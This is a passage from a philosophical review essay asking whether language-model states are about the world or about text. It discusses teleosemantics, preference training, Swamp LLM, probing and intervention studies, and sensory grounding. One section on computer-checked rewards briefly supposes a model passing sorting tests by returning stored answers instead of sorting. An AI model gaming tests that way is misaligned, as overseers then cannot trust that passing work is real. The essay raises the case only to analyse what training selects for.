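Cojocariu accepts that training involves genuine selection, but asks what it selects for. When a frog catches a fly, the thing the frog's visual state represents is also the food that keeps it alive. In preference training, by contrast, a judge compares an answer with her own beliefs and expresses a preference. Her beliefs about Australia, for example, are connected to Australia, but only her verdict on the text reaches the model. Cojocariu concludes that the model's link to the world derives from that of the judges.

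He identifies three differences between the model and an animal. The model learns from text rather than from encounters with things, its standard of success comes from people's connection to the world, and it is rewarded for good language rather than for coping with an environment. He thinks the corresponding features always occurred together in animals, so nobody noticed that teleosemantics depended on the combination.

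Sniffer dogs seem to be a counterexample. A dog learns to detect explosives because a handler, who knows where they are, rewards correct responses with a toy. The explosives themselves don't matter to the dog. Yet its trained response seems to be about explosives, and the dog is mistaken if it signals at an empty suitcase. A state can therefore acquire the function of tracking something in the world through a standard that someone else applies.

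However, the dog smells the suitcase, while a text-only model has no similar contact with Canberra. Cojocariu can still object that the model gets its information indirectly, but that objection belongs to the earlier dispute about whether text can connect a model to the world, and the use of judges adds little to that dispute.

Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, raises a related worry about simple machines. Engineers tune an oven's temperature controller and judge whether it keeps the temperature steady. If this kind of selection gives a language model's states content, it seems the controller's states should have content too. A teleosemanticist can reasonably accept that the controller has a state about temperature, since having such a state doesn't require a mind. But content is then a more ordinary property than many people expect when they ask whether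 a chatbot's vectors are about the world.

### When judges approve of falsehoods

A harder problem is that judges sometimes make mistakes. Training rewards the answer they prefer, whether or not it is true. Imagine 100 comparisons and two states that training could preserve, one that tracks the facts and another that tracks what judges can be expected to believe. The table shows how often each would lead to the preferred answer:

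| Judges' errors | Tracking the facts | Tracking predictable beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 10 unpredictable slips | 90 | 90 |
| 10 shared misconceptions | 90 | 100 |

If the judges make no errors, the two states do equally well, but Coelho Mollo and Millière still have a good reason to favour the facts. The judges prefer "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, so the fact affects training through their approval. Edges likewise affect vision through light, and we don't conclude that edge-detecting cells represent only light.

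Judges' random errors make little difference because no state can predict them. Shared misconceptions do more damage. If most judges think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training makes the true answer less likely and favors a state that tracks the judges' beliefs. The argument therefore depends on how real judges go wrong, which the simplified example leaves out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is another possible source of error because it only predicts what people would prefer.

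Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that preference feedback will make answers more suitable as conversation before it makes them more responsive to facts. If that is right, the first states this feedback selects may relate more to the listener than to the subject being discussed. But Reynolds also distinguishes the content of a statement from the process that makes it reliable. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is true in the same circumstances whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model that produces it because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports. An unreliable process therefore doesn't by itself stop a statement from being about the world.

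In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant concludes that language models do not directly represent the world. He thinks they represent a class of appropriate language that their makers construct. This fits the worry about approval, but Ruyant is asking what a whole model represents, in the sense in which scientific models represent things. His answer is compatible with some parts of a model being about the world. For comparison, a phrasebook as a whole represents what a traveller might suitably say, but one of its sentences can still be about the train to Paris.

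### Rewards that a computer checks

Developers can avoid some of these problems by training on tasks that a computer can check. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists of numbers. Another program runs the code on several lists and rewards the model if the results are correct. Nobody's opinion affects the score, so it is much harder to say that the model is learning what a human judge will approve.

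But people still have to choose the tests, and a program can pass them without doing its job. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, the model could write code that returns three stored answers. Passing the tests would then differ from sorting lists, just as approval can differ from truth. This problem is smaller with proof checkers because, unless the checker has a bug, it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Someone must still state the right theorem, since a correct proof of the wrong one would also earn the reward.

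These rewards are stronger evidence that training selects for correctness, but only about programs and proofs. A sceptic can say that a proof is itself a string of symbols, so the model is learning to track formal properties of text. Running a program is a physical event, but it provides no information about Canberra. A more relevant example would be a model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature and is rewarded according to a thermometer reading, because the reward would depend on the weather even if every judge had false beliefs about it.

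Reynolds discusses a different use of code, in which a model runs a program while answering a question and revises its work when a test fails. This lets the system correct a new error, but function depends on selection during training. A model could have a state selected for tracking the facts and still have no way to check them when it answers.

### What prediction alone might select

The argument from pre-training starts from the connection between prediction and compression, for which Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the model gave probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. Training a model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually occur is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text into fewer bits.

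Coelho Mollo and Millière add that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Suppose every entry in a diary has two sentences about that day's weather, chosen from 100 ways to convey that it rained and 100 ways to convey that it was dry. A model that memorised which sentences can follow one another would need to store 20,000 ordered pairs, 10,000 for each kind of weather. A model with an intermediate state for the weather would need only 400 connections, 200 from the possible first sentences to that state and 200 from that state to the possible second sentences. This difference creates pressure to represent the hidden cause of the text, which here is the weather.

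Prediction and compression are mathematically linked, but this doesn't guarantee that the best way to compress text is to represent its real causes. In the diary, the intermediate state could represent rain or only that the entry uses rainy-day sentences, and the text would compress equally well. If the diarist lies about the weather, the state helps prediction by tracking what the diarist claims. A large corpus contains writing by both astronomers and astrologers, so a good predictor has to keep track of what different writers believe. Those beliefs are also part of the world outside language, but tracking beliefs about planets is different from tracking planets.

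A model may also not learn the most efficient solution. The taxi models that Vafa and colleagues tested almost always predicted legal turns but had no coherent street map.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly claim only that pre-training can produce worldly functions in restricted domains, with Othello-GPT as their main example. A board game has a fixed set of pieces and positions, and its rules determine which moves are legal. Tracking the board is therefore an efficient way to predict the next move. Ordinary text has few rules of that kind, so they expect prediction to select states for tracking the world only in some contexts.

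Grindrod doubts that even this is plausible, at least for the kind of function that mental content is usually thought to need. Suppose someone trained a language model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing. The model could still learn to predict the text well, so predicting well doesn't require a relation to the world. This is a good objection to treating accurate prediction as proof of content about the world. But the same training method can select for different things when the data have different causes. A state that helps the model predict the artificial language might track only a rule of grammar, whereas one that helps it predict weather reports might track rain.

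Grindrod also points out that training on text can uncover hidden variables that the text never labels. For example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" seems to encode gender. But he suggests that these variables may be semantic properties of words. Compression is therefore a reason to expect hidden variables, but it doesn't show whether they belong to language or to the world.

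Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the argument to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without its parameters changing. Pre-training exposes a model to many implicit tasks, so it may learn a general method for working out what a new task requires. Some researchers have found that transformers can perform a form of optimisation while processing a prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if the task concerns the world, this process could temporarily select activations for a function that involves the world.

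One of their examples is Patel and Pavlick's experiment, in which GPT-3 learned to match colour words to RGB codes. They say that success depends on how the world is. This is doubtful, because GPT-3 did just as well with rotated codes, so success depended on the pairing in the prompt and not on the actual colours. The experiment supports the idea that a prompt can set a temporary standard, but not that the standard has to involve the world.

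### What word2vec's vectors describe

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory also applies teleosemantics to learned vectors, but concludes that they describe text. According to the summary of a talk at Umeå University, word2vec is a useful place to start because it is relatively simple, with no attention or fine-tuning.

Mallory's version of teleosemantics, like Millikan's, focuses on the consumer of a representation, the mechanism that uses it. For example, when a monkey gives a leopard alarm, the other monkeys are the consumers, and climbing a tree helps them if a leopard is nearby. The call both describes the situation and directs the monkeys to climb. Millikan calls signals that do both "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

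Mallory argues that word embeddings are of this kind, and that their descriptive content consists of facts about the contexts in which words appear. In word2vec, the natural candidate for the consumer is the calculation that uses a word's vector to estimate which words occur near it. The vector for "cat" both reflects which words occur near "cat" and leads the network to give those words a higher probability.

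This calculation would work just as well if the text were false. Suppose every writer in the corpus said that cats bark. A vector that made "bark" a likely neighbour of "cat" would be accurate about the corpus and help the network succeed at its task. Real cats would not affect whether the vector was correct, though they normally help explain what people write about them.

Mallory also argues that the embeddings are iconic in Millikan's sense, which means that changes from one representation to another correspond to changes in what they represent. For example, moving from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" would correspond to a change in the contexts that the vectors describe. On this view, word2vec's geometry plays a role in what its vectors represent, but they still don't represent the world.

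It is less clear how much the pushmi-pullyu label adds. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if teleosemanticists treat simple representations as pushmi-pullyu, their theory implies that all representations are. The label would then not distinguish embeddings from other representations, though Mallory's claim about what embeddings describe could still be right.

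### How one family of theories gives both answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes why a state has any content from why it has one content and not another. Mallory broadly agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière on why vectors can have content, because both accounts appeal to selected functions. The accounts differ on what the vectors represent, partly because they consider different systems.

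If the false belief that Sydney is Australia's capital is common in the training text, a word2vec vector that associates "Sydney" with "capital" helps the network predict nearby words. In preference training with well-informed judges, a state that leads a chatbot to call Sydney the capital makes the chatbot less successful. The same general theory can therefore treat the word2vec vector as being about text and a state in the chatbot as being about the world.

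Mallory starts with the needs of the mechanism that uses the vector, while Coelho Mollo and Millière start by asking what information training selected a state to carry. The two accounts can agree about a chatbot if the mechanism's job is to produce true answers, but they may disagree if its immediate job is only to predict the next token and the true answer is a later effect.

As with the magnetic bacteria, it is difficult to decide whether a state represents a nearer condition or a more distant one. A theorist who always prefers the nearer condition, which for a chatbot is the text, will extend Mallory's conclusion to most language models. A theorist who accepts more distant conditions needs evidence that they explain why the state survived training. Preference training can provide such evidence, but word2vec's training provides none.

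### Identical models with different histories

These theories make content depend on history, so two identical systems can differ in content. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998) calls them controversial for this reason. In the classic example, lightning in a swamp accidentally creates Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case called Swamp LLM. A model, M₁, goes through normal pre-training and post-training. A second model, M₂, starts with random parameters that happen to match M₁'s finished parameters exactly. M₂ was never trained, but it assigns the same probabilities as M₁ for every prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that M₁'s states can be about the world and M₂'s cannot. M₂'s states have no causal link to the world and no selected functions, so nothing about M₂ determines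 which of its outputs count as errors.

They also consider Lucky Pre-Training, in which M₂ does go through pre-training and by chance ends up with the parameters that M₁ has after both stages. No judge has selected M₂'s states for accuracy. If the argument from pre-training is right, some of these states may still have worldly content. But the states that get their content from preference training in M₁ will lack it in M₂.

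These verdicts mean that no probe or intervention on the finished models could reveal the difference in content, and that the difference need not affect behaviour. If M₁ and M₂ both advise a tourist to take a certain train to Paris, the tourist will arrive whichever model they ask. It seems strange to explain M₁'s good advice by saying that its states represent Paris when M₂ gives the same advice without representing anything.

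A defender can answer that the two models succeed for different reasons. M₁ gives good advice because training adapted it to facts about the world, while M₂ does so by an extraordinary coincidence. We often accept that identical objects can differ in status because of their histories. For example, a perfect copy of a banknote is counterfeit even if no shop can detect it. But a banknote's status matters because people have rules about who can issue money, so the comparison may not satisfy someone who wants content to explain what a model does.

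The account also has to explain how states first acquire content. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that Swamp LLM could acquire worldly functions quite quickly through fine-tuning. But if a single comparison about Canberra slightly changed billions of parameters, it would be hard to say which states now had a function, or whether one comparison was enough. They could say that functions develop gradually, but they would then have to accept borderline cases of content.

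Ordinary copying is less of a problem than Swamp LLM, which matches M₁ only by accident. A company that runs a chatbot on thousands of computers copies the same trained parameters onto each one. These copies exist because of the original's training, so they can inherit its functions, much as hearts inherit theirs from earlier hearts.

Pre-training and preference training are harder to separate outside thought experiments. Suppose a model's pre-training text includes many chatbot answers that people have already checked for accuracy. The model never goes through preference training, but people's judgments about truth have affected its data. This may be enough to give its states the function of tracking the world, but that depends on how indirect selection can be, which the two duplicate cases do not settle.

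### Contents that do not match human concepts

Bergman (2021) says that a version of teleosemantics has an indeterminacy problem when it fails to assign unique contents to some representations. This problem could arise in several ways at once for a language model. It may be unclear whether a state represents a city or text about the city, or whether it represents a true answer or an answer that judges approve. If the two candidates always occurred together during training, the state's history may not determine which one it represents.

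Coelho Mollo and Millière treat theories of content as scientific explanations, so they could choose whichever content best explains the model's successes and failures. If judges share a misconception and the model learns to repeat it, "what judges approve" explains the result better than "what is true". If judges always approve true statements and reject false ones, both explanations may work equally well, and the theory gives no good reason to choose between them.

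A state may instead have a definite content for which people have no simple word. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of language models may be partly or fully "alien". Models' training histories and standards of success differ from ours, so they may track features that help with prediction or reward but don't match our categories, even though people wrote the text they learned from.

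A model might have a state that becomes active for Canberra, Ottawa and Brasília but not for Paris or London. The state might represent capitals that are not their country's largest city. English has no short phrase for this, but a model could use a single direction in its activations for it, because the obvious answer is often wrong in these cases. A researcher who trained a probe to detect capitals might mislabel the state, as researchers at first did with the states representing discs in Othello-GPT.

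Unfamiliar content also makes errors harder to identify. If the state becomes active for Sydney, it may have misrepresented Sydney as a capital, or it may represent a broader category, such as cities that people confuse in questions about capitals. Someone could excuse any apparent mistake by inventing a category that includes it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a theory of content for neural networks should explain error and help predict what happens when researchers change a state. A proposed category is therefore more convincing if it predicts how the state will respond to new cities, or what will happen when the state is switched off, before anyone runs the test.

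## How to tell whether a model uses a match to the world or to text

Probes have shown that language-model vectors mirror parts of the world, but text mirrors the same parts. Suppose a model's vectors for colour words are arranged like the colours. Williams points out that this could be a coincidence. It could also be a side effect, if the model relies on its vectors matching how people use colour words, and that usage happens to be arranged like the colours. In either case, the match to the colours themselves would not explain anything the model does well.

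### Exploitation

A system exploits a correspondence if its use of the correspondence explains its success at a task. This idea comes mainly from Shea, who holds that representations are internal states with a usable relation to the world, such as correlation or correspondence. On his account, these states must also interact in internal processes to carry out some task.

The standard example is a rat finding its way. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular familiar place. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other, so the pattern of connections resembles a map. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest route to a goal while the rat stays where it is. If these models are right, the rat gets to its food quickly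 partly because the connections match the layout of its surroundings.

Shea uses the colour of neurons as a contrasting example. If neurons differed slightly in hue, the hues in someone's brain might happen to correspond to the brightness of the lamps in the room. Nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so this match could not affect what the person does. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, similarly count something as a vehicle only if the system is sensitive to it, so a neuron's firing rate can qualify but its colour or smell cannot.

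Williams turns Shea's account into two tests for language models. A relation between vectors passes the first, causal sensitivity, if later processing responds to it. Neuron colour fails this test because it doesn't affect later processing. The relation passes the second, success relevance, if the system does better at its task when the relation matches the target more closely. For example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain could be sensitive to the distances between its own activity patterns, but the match would fail the second test because the asteroids have nothing to do with how well the frog catches flies.

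Causal sensitivity is hard to establish. If researchers change one activation and the output changes, they have shown that the activation matters, but not that its distance or direction from another activation does. A model might also use one relation, such as the direction from a country to its capital, but not others, such as the distance between two capitals.

### How attention compares vectors

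In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that the design of transformers makes them good at using relations between vectors. The reason is the dot product, which attention uses to decide how much each token should draw on the others. A layer turns the current token's activation into a vector called a query, and each available token's activation into a vector called a key. Suppose the query is (1, 1) and two earlier tokens have the keys (2, 1) and (1, 0). Their dot products with the query are

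(1 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 3 and (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 1

If we ignore a scaling factor, the layer converts these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, in proportion to e³ and e¹. The current token therefore takes most of its information from the token with the key (2, 1). The weight depends on how the query and key are placed relative to each other, so neither determines it alone.

Older recurrent networks compress everything they have read into a single running state. Mallory says that they cannot use the relations between embeddings because they have no operation for computing them. Yet Williams traces the "king" − "man" + "woman" result to the vectors of a recurrent network. If Mallory is right, the researchers could use a relation that the network itself could not.

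Attention, however, compares queries and keys, which the layer computes from the activations with learned weights. So two activations can be close together without the layer treating them as similar, and the model may not use the distance that a researcher measures.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line and compare that count with the width. Its activations place both numbers along curves. Certain attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) rotate one curve to line up with the other, so that the dot product is large when the difference between the two numbers falls in a particular range. Several heads with different ranges together estimate how much room is left. When the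 researchers replaced the part of the activation that stood for 42 characters with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line.

This is strong evidence of causal sensitivity, and a closer match to the true count would clearly help the model predict line breaks. But the number of characters on a line is a fact about text, so the example shows only that a language model can exploit a correspondence with text, not with anything outside language.

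Mallory reserves the term "structural representation" for cases like this, where a computation acts on the relations between vehicles. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, denies that this is a separate category from analog representation. The liquid in a thermometer gets higher as the temperature rises, and Maley thinks a map does the same kind of thing in more dimensions. Mallory replies that the number of dimensions doesn't matter, because a medium can vary in many ways that no operation uses. A plain thermometer, for example, has no part that compares one reading with another. Maley sets aside what makes something a representation, so his theory may be a good way to classify representations, but the question about language models requires Mallory's distinction between structure that exists and structure that a system uses.

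They now agree on the smaller point that the mapping need not be one-to-one. Maley imagines a thermometer that moves in steps of one degree from 0 to 100. It has only 101 heights for infinitely many temperatures, but it still represents temperature. A language model's map could likewise be coarse and still represent what it maps.

Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, doubts that transformers have anything as rich as a map to exploit. He defines a format by the operations it supports. For example, a list can be sorted because it has an order, unlike a set. He argues that transformers support list-like formats at best, and that human language needs more structure. His examples come from OpenAI's first GPT, and he accepts that programmers can build rich formats from simple ones, such as a network of links from lookup tables.

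Larger models may do something similar. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer unstated relationships, even between invented names. The models mostly stored relationships as pairwise links and combined them when needed, rather than storing them as distances in one coordinate system. The researchers implanted "false memories" by changing a small set of internal states. This altered the models' behaviour in predictable ways, so the models were sensitive to the stored links.

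### The vector that turns countries into capitals

Williams's main evidence for causal sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023). They gave GPT2-Medium, a small OpenAI model, the capital of France as an example and asked it for the capital of Poland. They converted the activation at each layer into a prediction to see how the answer changed. The top prediction was "Poland" at first, and became "Warsaw" after the feedforward part of layer 19, which processes each token separately, added a vector to the activation.

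They extracted this vector and tried it on other countries. The prompts were nonsense, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times, so that nothing in them suggested capitals. Adding the vector still made "Beijing" the most likely word after "China".

A simplified example shows why this involves a relation between vectors. Suppose "Poland" is at (2, 1) and "Warsaw" is at (2, 4), so the vector from "Poland" to "Warsaw" is (0, 3). If "China" is at (8, 1), adding the same vector gives (8, 4). This produces the right answer only if "Beijing" is near that point, so "Beijing" must lie in roughly the same direction and at roughly the same distance from "China" as "Warsaw" does from "Poland". If "Beijing" were at (11, 2), the addition would not give the right answer.

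The method often failed. Across countries and territories, it raised the capital from roughly tenth place among the possible next words to third, and to first in only 21.3% of cases. In about 37% it had no real effect. The country's name usually stayed on top, though for Armenia the model predicted Vienna. The failure rate for US states was lower, about 20%. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had not learned the capitals of some rarely mentioned countries well, and they also blame the way the tokenizer splits certain names. The mechanism worked only for one-to-one relations, such as country to capital, and it contributed little when the answer was already in the prompt.

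So GPT2-Medium sometimes passes the test of causal sensitivity. The experiment provides much less evidence about success relevance, because the same mechanism also capitalised words and put verbs into the past tense. The relation between "silver" and "Silver" is between words, and the relation between "Poland" and "Warsaw" could be too, if the model has learned which city name people write after a question about a country's capital.

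Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* made a similar change in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", but when the researchers replaced its internal representation for Texas with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model used an intermediate step and did not simply associate Dallas with Austin. The result does not settle whether that step concerns Texas itself or the word "Texas", since either would lead to the same answer.

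A related experiment in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether changing the country a model assigns to a place also changes the region and continent. Researchers edited the activation for Tokyo so that the model would place it in France. If the model organises places in a hierarchy, it should then also place Tokyo in Western Europe and in Europe. An edit that moved Tokyo to China should leave it in Eastern Asia. The best method produced the expected changes in 30–45% of cases on average, depending on the model.

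Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani explain why such a test gives evidence about format. Female baboons keep track of a complicated social ranking, and one hypothesis is that they represent it in something like a family tree. Moving one baboon in a tree automatically changes her relation to all the others, whereas a set of sentences would need many separate corrections. The Tokyo result suggests that language models are organised somewhat like a tree. But a model could learn the same hierarchy from sentences that put Paris in France and France in Europe, so a successful edit would not show whether the tree matches geography or what people write about it.

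### Moving cities on the map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to testing success relevance because they changed how well a model's activations matched real geography. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two fairly small models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, then adjusted the activations in small steps to move the probe's estimate towards or away from a city's true location.

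In the most relevant experiment, GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence about which country a city is in. Its accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points after 80 steps towards the city's true location, and fell to nearly zero after 80 steps away from it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its best, so better coordinates could not help much, and they conclude that it uses an internal model of space.

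The fall is less impressive than it looks, because the two directions are not equivalent. For a linear probe trained on squared error, each step is proportional to the current error. Suppose the probe starts out 500 kilometres off and each step changes the error by 5%. Then 80 steps in each direction give

towards the truth: 500 × 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 8 km

away from it: 500 × 1.05⁸⁰ ≈ 25,000 km

Two places on Earth can be at most about 20,000 kilometres apart. An activation pushed this far no longer puts the city in the wrong country, and the model could fail simply because the activation is unlike anything it normally produces.

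Another of their experiments avoids this problem by aiming for a specific wrong place. They moved the model's activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires and passed it to a classifier they had trained to name a city's country. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, while those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. This would be expected if the coordinates mattered, but the shift was too small to change the classifier's answer, and the classifier was not part of the original model.

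### Harding's criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains what a cleaner intervention would require. She proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

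A successful probe establishes the first. To test for use, a researcher removes the information and checks whether performance gets worse, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. Harding measures removal by the uncertainty, or entropy, of the probe's answers. If g is the probe, h the activation and a the intervention, then

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Suppose a probe gives a 90% probability that a noun is singular, an entropy of 0.47 bits. An intervention that lowers that probability to 50% raises the entropy to 1 bit, the highest possible with two options. Because nobody knows exactly how the rest of the network uses the information, Harding requires the uncertainty to rise for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the network.

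One of Harding's examples is the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us", where the language model BERT rates "waves" as more likely than "wave". If BERT relies on the information that "man" is singular, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But damaging BERT's analysis of the sentence's grammar could have the same effect, so the intervention must leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Chen and colleagues' steps away from the truth do not clearly meet this condition. They also replace correct information with incorrect information, whereas Harding's test would only remove the correct information.

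*Use and usability*, a 2026 paper on the concept of representation, makes the related point that information in a convenient format may not count as a representation if it never reaches any other part of the brain.

The third criterion is meant to explain failures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a network whose task depends on whether two faces have the same expression. If the state that normally tracks sameness treats two different expressions as the same, and the network gives a wrong answer as a result, it is natural to say that the state has misrepresented the faces. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion, arguing that misrepresentation alone does not explain anything. Dropping it may be reasonable when deciding whether a state represents something, but is less helpful when deciding whether the state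 represents Paris or text about Paris, since the two differ mainly in what would count as an error.

Harding's criteria do not settle that choice either, because she deliberately lets the researcher stipulate the task to avoid the grounding problem. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general. A more specific difficulty for the grounding problem is that researchers will find that GPT-Neo uses information to do whichever task they score it on, whether that is geography or predicting text.

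### If the capital moved to Kraków

Williams therefore needs a way to determine a model's task that does not depend on who is testing it. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people had not heard and still wrote "Warsaw". A model trained before the change would continue "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". That answer would be wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write.

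Williams follows Shea in judging success by the system's history, as teleosemanticists do. On this view, an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind made the behaviour persist. Pre-training reinforces "Warsaw" because the word occurs in the text, while post-training can reinforce true answers because they are true, as Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue. So "Warsaw" would be a success for a model that had only pre-training, but a failure for a chatbot whose post-training rewarded accuracy.

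Some teleosemanticists might dispute the second verdict. Harding notes that they disagree about whether a state misrepresents when it has worked normally but its surroundings have changed. The chatbot's answer would still be false, just as an old map that marks Warsaw as the capital would be out of date.

The task does not determine which correspondence a model uses. A model that has only been pre-trained could still use geography to predict text. For example, to imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capital and then choose a plausible mistake. A model could also use only associations between the names of countries and cities.

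Williams says Chen and colleagues should have scored their models' answers by how probable they were as text, not by whether they were true, because neither model had been through preference training. He is right in principle, but it probably makes little difference here, since people usually write the correct country for a city. His more serious criticism is that Chen and colleagues varied only the match to geography and never compared it with a match to word statistics.

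### Testing geography against word statistics

Williams proposes an experiment in which researchers adjust the arrangement of a model's activations at some layer to match the real world more closely, and separately adjust it to match the statistics of text more closely. The change that improved performance more would indicate which correspondence the model uses. Weakening that correspondence should also hurt performance more than weakening the other.

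The experiment needs cases where a country's capital is not the city most often mentioned with it. Williams suggests Australia, which people probably mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria, which they probably mention more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. In the simplified model that adds (0, 3) to a country to find its capital, "Canberra" might be at (5, 4), "Sydney" at (6, 4) and "Australia" at (5.5, 1). Adding the vector then gives (5.5, 4), halfway between the two cities. Moving "Australia" to (5, 1) would improve the match to the real capitals, while moving it to (6, 1) would improve the match to the most common pairings. Researchers would make many such changes and compare how each type affects the model's success, measured by the standard that fits its training.

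Recent studies have done different parts of this experiment. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* and Qin and colleagues intervene on relations inside models. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests word statistics as a rival explanation, and finds that simple word vectors reproduce much of what probes recover about places and dates. It also examined individual words, and found that places further south were closer to words such as "mozambican", "australians" and "dengue". Closeness to some words had a correlation of up to 0.45 with a coordinate, although none of these words gives a coordinate. This result is about decoding, so it shows that text could supply the map, but not which match a language model uses.

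The scoring method could partly determine the result in advance. Suppose a chatbot is scored on naming capitals correctly, and its later layers pick the nearest city. Moving "Australia" towards Canberra is then bound to improve the score, even if the original arrangement came from word associations. A better test would score the model on something the researchers had not built into the change. For example, moving a small town's activation to its true location should also improve the model's answers about which towns are further north or how long a drive would take. If the model only got better at naming the town's country, a link between the two names would explain the result just as well.

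It is also unclear which statistics should represent text. Raw co-occurrence may favour Sydney, but "Canberra" probably follows the words "The capital of Australia is" more often than "Sydney" does, and a transformer can learn that pattern too. The circle of months that survived in the experiment by Karkada and colleagues shows how hard it is to isolate one statistic. Even if researchers showed that geography explains a model's success better than simple co-occurrence does, a defender of the text view could always propose a more complicated statistic.

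Each such proposal makes the text view harder to distinguish from its rival. A statistic that was accurate for Canberra, obscure towns and driving times would match geography almost perfectly, so any change to the activations that improved their match to the statistic would also improve their match to geography, and vice versa. Williams says that his experiment works only if the two targets differ. Where they do not, the remaining evidence is about the model's training history, particularly whether training preserved the arrangement because it fitted the places or because it fitted the text.

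## Whether images, senses or a body are needed

In a model trained only on text, it is hard to separate the world from what people write about it. Developers can also train models on photographs or connect them to robots. Many philosophers and psychologists think something like this is necessary, because they believe all meaning depends on the senses.

### The case for the senses

Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and Hume that all simple ideas first come from impressions. The modern form of this belief in psychology is grounded cognition. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* describes it as originally a reaction to the theory that concepts are amodal symbols, which belong to no particular sense. In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that people think with perceptual symbols, which derive from brain activity during perception and action.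 Thinking about football would then partly reactivate the experience of seeing a pitch or kicking a ball. Grounded cognition covers abstract concepts too. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, give the example of art, which someone might understand through a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

Harnad's own solution to the symbol grounding problem is of the same kind. Besides internal copies of sensory input, he proposed categorical representations, which keep only the features that help to distinguish members of a category, such as horses, from other things. A learner who has the categories "horse" and "stripes" can then learn "zebra" from a description, without having seen one.

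### A thinker without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that thinking does not require senses. He counts a capacity as sensory if it involves input from outside, sensory experience or picture-like representation. His counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any of these. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna gave a similar example, a floating man who comes into existence in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists. But the floating man has eyes and limbs that he could use, so Chalmers imagines an AI system with no inputs, which thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

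His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We can conceive of such a system without any obvious contradiction.
2. Whatever we can conceive in this way is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. The best candidates for such a reason all fail.
4. So a thinker without senses is possible.

The third step needs the most support. One theory that might support it is that sensory representations are part of every concept. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports this for "red" but not for "two". Even if it were true of all human concepts, other thinkers might be different, and he notes that Barsalou, who defends the theory, allows for AI systems with amodal concepts. Another is that all thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. Putnam's Twin Earth makes this plausible for "water", but it is hard to construct a similar case for "plus". Chalmers objects in the same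 way to theories that tie thought to the body, to action or to external tools, which may be true of some thought but have not been shown to be true of all of it.

This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a system without senses could have no thoughts whatever. It leaves open what would make the system's states about numbers, since Chalmers explicitly offers no theory of content. Arithmetic is also the easiest case, because number words may not refer to particular objects in the first place. For other concepts, Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would be badly limited. He also considers a thinker that can receive and produce language but has no other senses, which is closer to a language model:

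| Concept | No input at all | Language only |
|---|---|---|
| two, and, cause | yes | yes |
| Barack Obama, water | only through a description | yes |
| red, loud, painful | in part | in part |
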